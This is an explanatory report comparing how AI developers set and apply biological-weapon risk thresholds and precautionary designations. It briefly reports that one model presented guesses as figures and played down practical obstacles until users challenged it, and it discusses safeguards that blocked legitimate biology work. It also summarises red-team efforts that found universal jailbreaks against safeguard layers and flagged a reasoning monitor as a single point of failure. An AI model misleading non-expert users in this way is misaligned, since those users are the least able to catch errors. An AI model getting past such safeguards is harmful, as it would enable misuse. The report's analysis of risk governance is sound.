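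The main safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks them and can block an answer. Staff and automated systems look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban and in extreme cases report to the police. OpenAI also pays selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks, and it planned to give vetted institutions a less restricted version. Like Anthropic, it assumed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, so it concentrated on defending against attacks that keep working.

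Each layer of safeguards sometimes failed in testing. The trained model gave safe responses to 88% of the hardest prompts from biologists trying to elicit unsafe ones, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI says it fixed each of these problems or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

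Two outside groups tried to get around the whole system. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on it and got past some layers but never all of them. It judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way, but warned that the monitoring of the agent's reasoning could be a single point of failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven, but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the system card.

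Participants in OpenAI's only study of novices also used the protected version of ChatGPT agent. Contractors trained in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about making biological agents, one with ordinary internet resources and one with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. Between 33 and 48 people took each version.

| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent |
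|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the gain exceeded that. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99. In a one-sided test, values so close to 1 are evidence that the true gain was below the benchmark, though a smaller gain remains possible. The study is therefore mildly reassuring about the safeguards, but it cannot be used to determine whether the underlying model had reached High. OpenAI also cited it as evidence that users could not assemble dangerous knowledge piece by piece over many sessions, which a one-hour quiz can hardly show.

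### How outsiders received the decision

Biosecurity specialists at NTI welcomed the decision. Nikki Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for inviting outside testing. Teran also thought the "real test" would be how the protections performed in use. Teran asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access, and how quickly it could stop an attacker.

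Mowshowitz also approved of the reasoning. He argued that companies should have safeguards in place when they might need them, and that the decision carried extra weight because OpenAI was harder to dismiss as paranoid than Anthropic. But he found it hard to verify how effective OpenAI's wider biosecurity work was. The newsletter Transformer argued more broadly, in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, that the public was relying on the goodwill of AI companies. A week earlier, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information.

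Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, sounded more certain than the system card. He called the risk "very real" and said that releasing the agent without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Nolan reported in Fortune. He argued that materials are easier to get for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill. An unprotected agent could help more people gain that knowledge.

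Outsiders can check security against theft less than any other part of the decision. The framework requires a long list of security practices for a High model, including strict access limits, continuous monitoring and independent audits. In the system card, OpenAI wrote two short paragraphs about security, largely repeating the wording of its June notice, which it published when it had no High model to protect. It did not state that it met the High security standard or describe any control in enough detail for an outsider to judge. Anthropic also left out a good deal when it described its own controls, but it explained how an employee gets access to the weights.

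## Do developers' biological thresholds describe the same line?

Developers' biological thresholds describe the same danger but not quite the same line. All the large American developers worry that a model could help people with little expertise make a biological weapon, but they measure that help against different baselines and have different rules for inconclusive tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, saw more agreement among its members, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, described an "emerging consensus". It found "slight variations on the same core" threshold in their frameworks. That threshold is whether a model helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other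 available resources do.

### Three definitions side by side

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its threshold for weapons in the summer of 2025 was CBRN uplift 1, from version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
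| Weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Known biological or chemical threats | CBRN weapons that could cause a mass casualty event |
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Significant help that substantially increases the ability to cause such an event |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No use of generative AI |
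| Burden of proof | Staff must show that the model is far enough below the line | Overall judgement, with no rule for doubtful cases | An alert below the line leads to further study, with no rule for doubtful cases |
| What follows | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | High security controls, and High safeguards before outside release | A reviewed safety case before general release, and moderate security |

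In the first row, "low-resourced" describes an attacker's means, while "novice" describes their training. A trained biologist with no money is low-resourced but not a novice. A wealthy group without scientists fits Anthropic's definition, which assumes the attackers have funding, but may not fit Google DeepMind's.

The thresholds also cover different weapons. OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its High threshold, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. A model that helped only with radiological weapons could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

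The definitions also leave unclear how many people the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices, or all of them, to create a threat. The same objection applies to the other two definitions.

The other American developers vary more. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help with a known weapon for someone with a science education, while its Critical level covers help for a low-skilled person. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which seems to demand more than Anthropic's "significantly help". Meta asks whether small groups with low or moderate skills could succeed at complex laboratory work. xAI also has a framework, as METR notes, but the misuse results in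 xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) include how often the model complies with harmful requests. A low rate means the model usually refuses, but it doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind made its first determination of this kind on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. The model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models that the company ran its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

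Google DeepMind's tests include "early warning evaluations". The company sets each test's alert threshold below the critical capability level, so that the alert goes off if a model might reach that level before the next round of testing. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical capability level itself.

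The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them from the company. They considered a set of attack scenarios from the perspective of an attacker with few resources, and estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chances without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial help at some stages compared with web searches.

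The other results were weaker evidence. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry that the company reported. Its answers to open questions were often more detailed than its predecessors' and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get an attacker through all the hardest steps. Outside testers, who had only interim results, found occasional mistakes that take expert knowledge to notice, which matters because the threshold is about people who may lack it. The company did not publish the experts' estimates or say what result triggers the alert, so outsiders cannot tell whether Deep Think only just triggered it.

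Google DeepMind then went further than the alert, writing that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached the critical level. As a precaution, it released the model with extra safeguards, including measures to block dangerous answers, human review of suspicious conversations and the power to disable accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company considered its existing security against theft sufficient. Its framework required only the second of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, on the grounds that attackers with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal a model.

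### How an alert differs from a precaution

An alert is a definite finding that a model has reached a threshold below the critical level. Google DeepMind concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, and could have been confident of that while believing the model was still well short of the critical level. A precautionary determination, by contrast, includes no finding that the model has reached any threshold.

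An alert and a precautionary determination also have different consequences. After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards and can include halting deployment, but it may involve only more testing if the model is still far from the level. A developer that makes a precautionary determination has already decided to apply the safeguards.

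The company's cybersecurity alert did not involve this kind of doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then Deep Think, set off the alert for help with serious cyberattacks. Google DeepMind added safeguards and tested more often, but it reported that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, because the model still struggled with the most realistic challenges. Such an alert can last for several generations of models. ConductAtlas, a website that monitors changes to technology companies' documents, quotes a later model card in which Google reported the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

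Deep Think's CBRN result was both an alert and a precaution, and it was easy to misread. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", although the company had confirmed only the alert. Alerts are also difficult to use as reference points because the developer can move the threshold. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

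### One model, three verdicts

A hypothetical example shows where the three companies' rules give different answers. Suppose people with science degrees but no training in biology write plans for making a known biological weapon, and experts score the plans out of 100. Assume that the people and the weapon fall under all three definitions, and that each company would count a threefold gain as significant, though none has said so. The table shows the gain over each baseline for two possible results.

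| Baseline | Average without the model | Gain if the average with the model is 45 | Gain if it is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 16 | 2.8 times | 3.1 times |
| No generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Online resources of 2023 (Anthropic) | 20 | 2.25 times | 2.5 times |

With a result of 45, the gain is below three on every baseline. But the trial was small, and the true average could be as high as 63, which would put the gain above three on every baseline. On this result, the companies agree that the model is probably below the line but might not be.

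The three companies differ at the next step, when they decide what to do about the doubt. Anthropic's staff cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, so the company's policy requires it to apply ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such duty and could clear the model. Google DeepMind would probably declare an alert and study the model further, and it could decide for or against safeguards.

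With a result of 50, the companies' answers differ one step earlier, at the baseline. OpenAI's best estimate is now above the line, while the other two companies' are still below it.

In 2025 the companies' decisions were more alike than their rules. All three applied extra safeguards when they were in doubt, but only Anthropic had committed in writing to do so.

### What a moving baseline does

The three baselines in the example give fairly similar answers. The difference is bigger between a baseline that stays at a fixed date and one that moves with the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI chose fixed dates for their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how Amazon, Meta and Microsoft instead compare a model with whatever else is available. For Microsoft this includes models whose weights anyone can download, and for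 Meta it includes other companies' most advanced models.

If the baseline moves with each new model, the danger can grow without any model crossing the line. Suppose a company draws the line at a 50% gain over existing tools, and each new model is 20% more helpful than the best one before it. No model crosses the line, but after five models an attacker gets about 2.5 times as much help as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". One reason OpenAI gave for classifying ChatGPT agent as High was its worry that minor gains had added up, which makes sense only if the baseline is fixed.

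A moving baseline also lets the least careful developer shift the line for everyone else. Once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a second model with the same abilities adds very little to what is already available, so it can fall below a line that the first model crossed.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. Anthropic explained that it measures against 2023 to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. But over time a fixed baseline becomes less useful for judging what a developer's safeguards achieve. If attackers can already get the same help from a freely available model, a new model still counts as over the line, and strict safeguards on it burden its users while preventing little. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this could handicap careful developers, who may not be able to sustain such safeguards without industry-wide or international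 standards. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against, because it becomes difficult to find people who can work as if it were still 2021.

Google DeepMind's baseline is partly fixed. It excludes generative AI, so one AI model cannot raise the baseline for the next. But it doesn't specify a date, and the rest of the internet keeps changing. Some of what people now find online was written with AI, so "no generative AI" is less clear than it sounds.

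The best solution is probably to use a fixed baseline for deciding what a model can do and a current one for deciding how much a particular safeguard would help. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to this, since they fix the baseline for the threshold but may relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. A red line needs a fixed baseline, because a limit that rises with every new model may never stop any of them.

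### Efforts to agree on a definition

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a partial common method. It advised developers to judge a model on several kinds of evidence together, and it listed abilities that could indicate a model had crossed the threshold, from helping to obtain materials to doing biological research independently. It also recommended treating the threshold mainly as a signal to assess the model further or add safeguards, since information alone may not enable a novice to overcome the practical obstacles.

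But the Forum left the hardest questions open, including what "significant" means, how much evidence is enough and which baseline to use. Its summary compares a model with "other available resources", which could mean those of 2021, 2023 or today. A few months earlier, METR (2025) had noted that there was also no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum discussed the baseline again in June 2025 and still called it an open question. It suggested, as one approach, that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. This could make developers' safeguards more similar without a common definition. It would also tie each company's standard to its competitors' practices, which is the weakness of a moving baseline.

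Google DeepMind has since moved further from the shared wording. In September 2025, seven weeks after it released Deep Think, it published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* with a new definition of CBRN uplift 1. A model now reaches the level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help in certain scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, so this is arguably a better measure of risk, but it is harder to compare with definitions based on what a novice can do.

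Google DeepMind kept that definition in April 2026 and added a lower level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also raised the security it recommends for models that reach CBRN uplift 1, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. That brought its safeguards closer to Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which also cover organised cybercrime. But Google DeepMind, one of the Forum's largest members, was still using its own wording and baseline almost a year after the Forum announced a consensus.

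## What does "we cannot rule it out" establish?

"We cannot rule it out" can be a good reason to protect a model even when it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Taken literally, it means only that the developer's tests did not show that the model was harmless. How much more outsiders can infer depends on how often the developer would reach the same conclusion about a harmless model.

### When precaution is worth the cost

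A developer in doubt should apply safeguards if p × H > C, where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H is the harm the safeguards would avert if the model has it, and C is the cost of the safeguards. The break-even probability is C/H. If H is 20 times C, the safeguards are worth applying once p exceeds 5%, so even a developer that is 90% sure its model lacks the capability should apply them.

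H includes only the harm that working safeguards prevent, so a designation averts nothing while the safeguards are off. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). C includes the legitimate work that safeguards block. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, then its top general-release model, by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If such a change lets little dangerous material through, it lowers the break-even probability, so precaution becomes sensible for models that are less likely to be dangerous.

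### How much to infer from a designation

A hypothetical example shows what outsiders can learn from a precautionary designation. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 new models are over the line, so an untested model has a 30% chance of being over it. One developer designates every model it cannot clear. It designates 98% of the models over the line, but because its tests are often inconclusive, it also designates 60% of those under it. Another developer designates a model only when it has positive evidence that the model is over the line. It designates 50% of the models over the line and 5% of those under it.

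Bayes' rule gives the chance that a designated model really is over the line. For the precautionary developer, this is (0.98 × 0.30) / (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70), or 41%. The same result comes from counting models:

| | Precautionary rule | Rule requiring proof |
|---|---|---|
| Designated models over the line | 294 | 150 |
| Designated models under the line | 420 | 35 |
| Chance that a designated model is over the line | 294 of 714, or 41% | 150 of 185, or 81% |
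| Chance that an undesignated model is over the line | 6 of 286, or 2% | 150 of 815, or 18% |

The precautionary designation raises the chance of danger only from 30% to 41%. A clearance under the same rule is far more informative, because it cuts the chance to 2%. If the developer instead requires proof of danger, a designation is strong evidence of danger, but a clearance still leaves an 18% chance.

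The precautionary developer is wrong about most of the models it designates, but it makes much better decisions if safeguards cost 1 unit per model and each unprotected model over the line causes 20 units of harm. The precautionary rule then costs 714 units in safeguards and allows 120 units of harm, for a total of 834. The rule requiring proof costs 185 units in safeguards and allows 3,000 units of harm, for a total of 3,185. Precaution has the lower total whenever the harm from one unprotected model over the line is more than about 3.7 times the cost of safeguarding one model.

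A ban needs a higher probability to be justified. Suppose that forbidding a model's release would avert the same 20 units of harm but sacrifice 15 units of benefit. The break-even probability would be 75%, which the 81% designation meets and the 41% designation does not. That figure would fall if a ban averted more harm than safeguards do, as it well might. But a treaty that prohibited every model with a precautionary designation would need a separate argument, because the developer's argument for safeguards would not be enough.

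The 2% figure also applies only to a developer that won't clear a model unless it can show that the model is under the line. Real clearances, such as those of Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, have been looser.

Precaution can also give a developer less reason to find out whether its model has crossed the threshold. In the example, the developer would withdraw the safeguards only if new evidence lowered the chance of danger from 41% to 5%. That evidence would have to be about 13 times as likely for a model below the threshold as for one above it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it might analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards were in place, because the answer would matter less to its overall assessment of risk. This is a reasonable use of a company's time, but it may leave outsiders waiting a long time for a firmer finding.

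### Evidence gathered since 2025

The most direct evidence about novices is the randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, in which about four people with AI and five with only the internet completed the core tasks. By a rough calculation, such a result is about 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled novices' chances of success. If a model is over the line when it doubles those chances, the trial would lower the 41% probability in the example to about 22%, still far above the break-even point of 5%. The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 were less dangerous than feared, but it is too small to justify removing safeguards.

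The trial is more informative about hands-on skill. After its small pilot, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger laboratory study in 2025, partly to measure how much a lack of practical skill holds back novices working without AI. In the 2026 trial, more than nine in ten people without AI did not complete the core tasks, so that lack of skill seems to be a considerable obstacle.

Anthropic ran new trials on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026, largely because of the model's hacking skills. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

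| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's line for a notable result | | Below 1.8 |

The biologists with Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but none of them wrote a complete protocol. The groups were small, and the group with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps partly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three.

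The runs the model did alone may matter most for a threshold about novices. Claude Mythos Preview did about as well alone as biologists did using it, so the biologists' training seems to have added little to the written result. A novice who copied the model's protocol might therefore have done nearly as well on the written task. But Anthropic stresses that there is still a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

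Other tests of the same model were less reassuring. More than a dozen experts questioned Claude Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had decided to treat that score as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. CB-1 is the company's 2026 threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The model also scored 81% and 94% on the two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's 80% cutoff.

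Some results were above Anthropic's lines and others below, so it concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. It applied the safeguards anyway. Eleven months after Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had a much stronger model and more evidence, but it still could not say whether the model passed CB-1.

By September 2026 Anthropic was describing its position in two ways. In the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". Later in the same document, it wrote that certainty was difficult and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having those capabilities. The first statement reads like a finding that the model crossed the threshold and the second describes a precaution, and a lawyer or regulator could quote either.

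### "Not crossed", with growing doubt

By contrast, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview did not cross CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reworded CB-2 during 2026, and by September the question was whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

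According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross that line either, because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only specialists would notice. For example, it presented guesses as figures and described practical obstacles as unimportant until users challenged it. These are serious weaknesses in an adviser to non-experts, who are the least likely to challenge it.

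One of Anthropic's experiments points the other way. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

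That looks much like replacing scarce experts, which is what CB-2 is about. But the exercise does not show that Claude Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold. An ordinary specialist in plant diseases is easier to find than one of the few people in the world who could design a new weapon, and Anthropic describes no comparison group that worked without the model. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but their opinion is much weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

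Anthropic gives a lot of weight to the fact that no expert has rated any of its models as highly as a world-leading specialist. Few people rated Claude Mythos 5.1, perhaps fewer than ten, and only three of them were chemistry experts. Two of the three found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Even if a third of all such experts would give the model the top rating, there would be about a 30% chance that none of these three did ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). The absence of a top rating is therefore weak evidence about chemistry. It is better evidence about biology, where experts who had tested both Claude Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the newer model no higher.

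The experts also mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects had worse judgement than the released model, and this slightly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the verdict. Automated tests don't depend on small panels, but they cover only parts of the work. On a test of predicting how RNA sequences behave, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people. Its results improved on every measure when it had more time and could study earlier attempts, so the standard score understates what a patient user could get from it.

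OpenAI has begun to test some of the abilities that Anthropic's experts found lacking. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another test, the model is asked to invent methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for novelty and accuracy. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. Tests like these could eventually make verdicts depend less on a few experts' impressions.

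Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. In a new exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

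Mowshowitz agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of CB-2, but asked what result would have led Anthropic to a different verdict. He doubted that Anthropic's method would detect a decisive change in advance. The verdict is hard to use as a reference point for other models if nobody knows what would count as crossing the limit. Outside evaluators could help, but METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 under an agreement that covered the automation of AI research, not biology.

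The verdicts on CB-2 resemble clearances under the rule requiring proof that a model has crossed the line. Nobody can ethically test whether a model would help someone build and release a new weapon, so evidence that it could is always incomplete. A developer can conclude that a model is below the line by pointing to one missing ability, but seems to need evidence about every step to conclude that it is above. If Anthropic had applied to CB-2 the burden of proof that Claude Opus 4 could not meet in 2025, Claude Mythos 5 would probably have failed too.

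Anthropic considered more than the verdict when it chose safeguards. It restricted access to more kinds of biology research on Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 than on weaker models, even though it placed both below CB-2. For version 5.2, it released Fable to the public with strong biology safeguards and required biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This fits the cost-benefit rule well, since safeguards can be worthwhile long before the most likely answer is "crossed". But Anthropic had not published what would trigger the extra restrictions, so another developer could reach the same verdict and add none.

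### Warning levels between the thresholds

One remedy would be to set warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. Each would describe the removal of a particular obstacle, such as the need for a specialist to correct the model's mistakes, and would trigger a safeguard that the developer had promised in advance. Partial evidence would then be enough to require more protection, even if the developer had not shown that the model could help with a whole weapon. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have to explain why.

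The levels could use measurements that developers already collect. Suppose Anthropic had promised to restrict advanced biology research on any model that saved a team more than ten working days in its standard exercise. Claude Opus 5.5, at 8.4 days, would have stayed below the level, and Claude Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would have crossed it. A level based on whether graders could tell generalists from specialists might have applied to Claude Mythos 5.1 two months earlier.

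The main objection is that warning levels would add vague thresholds to a system whose current ones Anthropic finds ambiguous. A figure such as ten days depends on the graders' guesses and on which task the developer chooses, so it is less precise than it looks. Google DeepMind's similar alert thresholds are easy to misread, and the company can change them.

The objection is strong against a long series of levels but weaker against one or two. A level that only triggers extra safeguards does not have to mark the exact point where danger begins, because an error would block some research rather than ban a model. But the level must use a published measurement and trigger a specific safeguard. The developer should also have to set the cutoff before testing the model, and outside graders should score the results.

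## Does the designation still mean anything when most frontier models carry it?

By late 2026, nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models had a biological designation, so outsiders could no longer learn much from it about which leading models were more dangerous. The designation can still determine the minimum safeguards a model needs, but that only works while the developer controls the model.

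### How the label spread

OpenAI made its second biological designation three weeks after its first, for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied it to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length, but not to the faster gpt-5-main. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating a whole family of models as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and two GPT-6.2 models in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

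| Date | Model | Biological designation | Precaution or finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open weights) | None | Found not to reach High |
| 7 August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | High | Precaution |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | None | Kept on ASL-2 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Precaution |
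| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Precaution |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | "Treating" them as High |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Precaution |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Worded both ways |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Worded both ways |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | Placed at High |

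The two models without a label, both from 2025, are a small model and an open-weight model. The table omits Google DeepMind because its early-warning alerts are not directly comparable.

Claude Sonnet 5 carries the label, although it is a mid-range model. Anthropic reported that it scored 79% and more than 80% on the two long virology tasks, close to Claude Opus 4 and well above Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left on ASL-2 a year earlier. The scores may not be perfectly comparable, but they suggest that Anthropic applied the label to its mid-range models at roughly the level where it had first applied it to a top model.

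The evidence for the designation has not become firmer as quickly as the designation has spread. OpenAI wrote that it had determined GPT-6 Astra reaches the High level in biology, but wrote in the same document that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same ambiguity.

OpenAI also made its first High designation in cybersecurity in February 2026, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, which gave outsiders a new way to tell models apart. In biology, OpenAI's top models have stayed at High since July 2025.

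### Why almost every new model gets it

One reason is that models became more capable. For example, Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Claude Mythos 5 beat specialized protein models by reasoning alone, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. But progress has been uneven. On OpenAI's 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, or 45% if every refusal counts as correct. Both figures are below OpenAI's line of 54% and not far from the 43% that OpenAI first reported for o3 in April 2025.

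Developers also apply the designation by default once the safeguards exist. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, with no human trials or expert probing, because neither was its most capable model. It reasoned that both were more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated as having CB-1 capabilities. With the safeguards in place, Anthropic considered each model's exact capability level "less consequential". But Anthropic had applied that label to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a precaution. Comparing a new model with an older one can show that the new model is at least as capable, but not that the older one had crossed the threshold.

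The third reason is that nearly every new model now passes the tests that once distinguished between models. GPT-6 Astra scored above OpenAI's line on three of its four tests for the High threshold, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of them because they may be too easy for current models. One of the passes also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, the model got 38 right, or 63%, below the 80% line. OpenAI then counted refusals and partial answers as correct, which raised the score to 54, or 90%. This avoids underestimating a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. But training a model to refuse more can also push its score over the line, and OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its reported scores mostly to such training.

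Anthropic has a similar problem. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Claude Mythos 5 to be the stronger model, partly because of an experiment in which each model planned a protein-design project by itself in 24 hours on a budget of $10,000. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Claude Opus 5 delivered 17, and the other delivered none because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs, two of them with an early version of Claude Opus 5, are weak evidence for ranking the models, but they showed a difference that did not appear in the automated tests.

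Designation by default probably explains most of the 2026 entries in the table. The saturated tests then make the label hard to remove.

### Has the label lost its use as a signal?

If 19 out of 20 new models carry a label, a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing from seeing it on the next one, and would learn much more from its absence. A year earlier, the label distinguished Claude Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, and ChatGPT agent from o3.

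Anthropic's products show how little the CB-1 label now distinguishes between models. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards block a biology question, the question goes to an Opus model. Since the summer of 2026, that has been Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Both models are below CB-2, but Opus 5 serves as the safer substitute for Fable 5. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* similarly argues that developers now make many of their real decisions in the grey area before a model clearly crosses a threshold.

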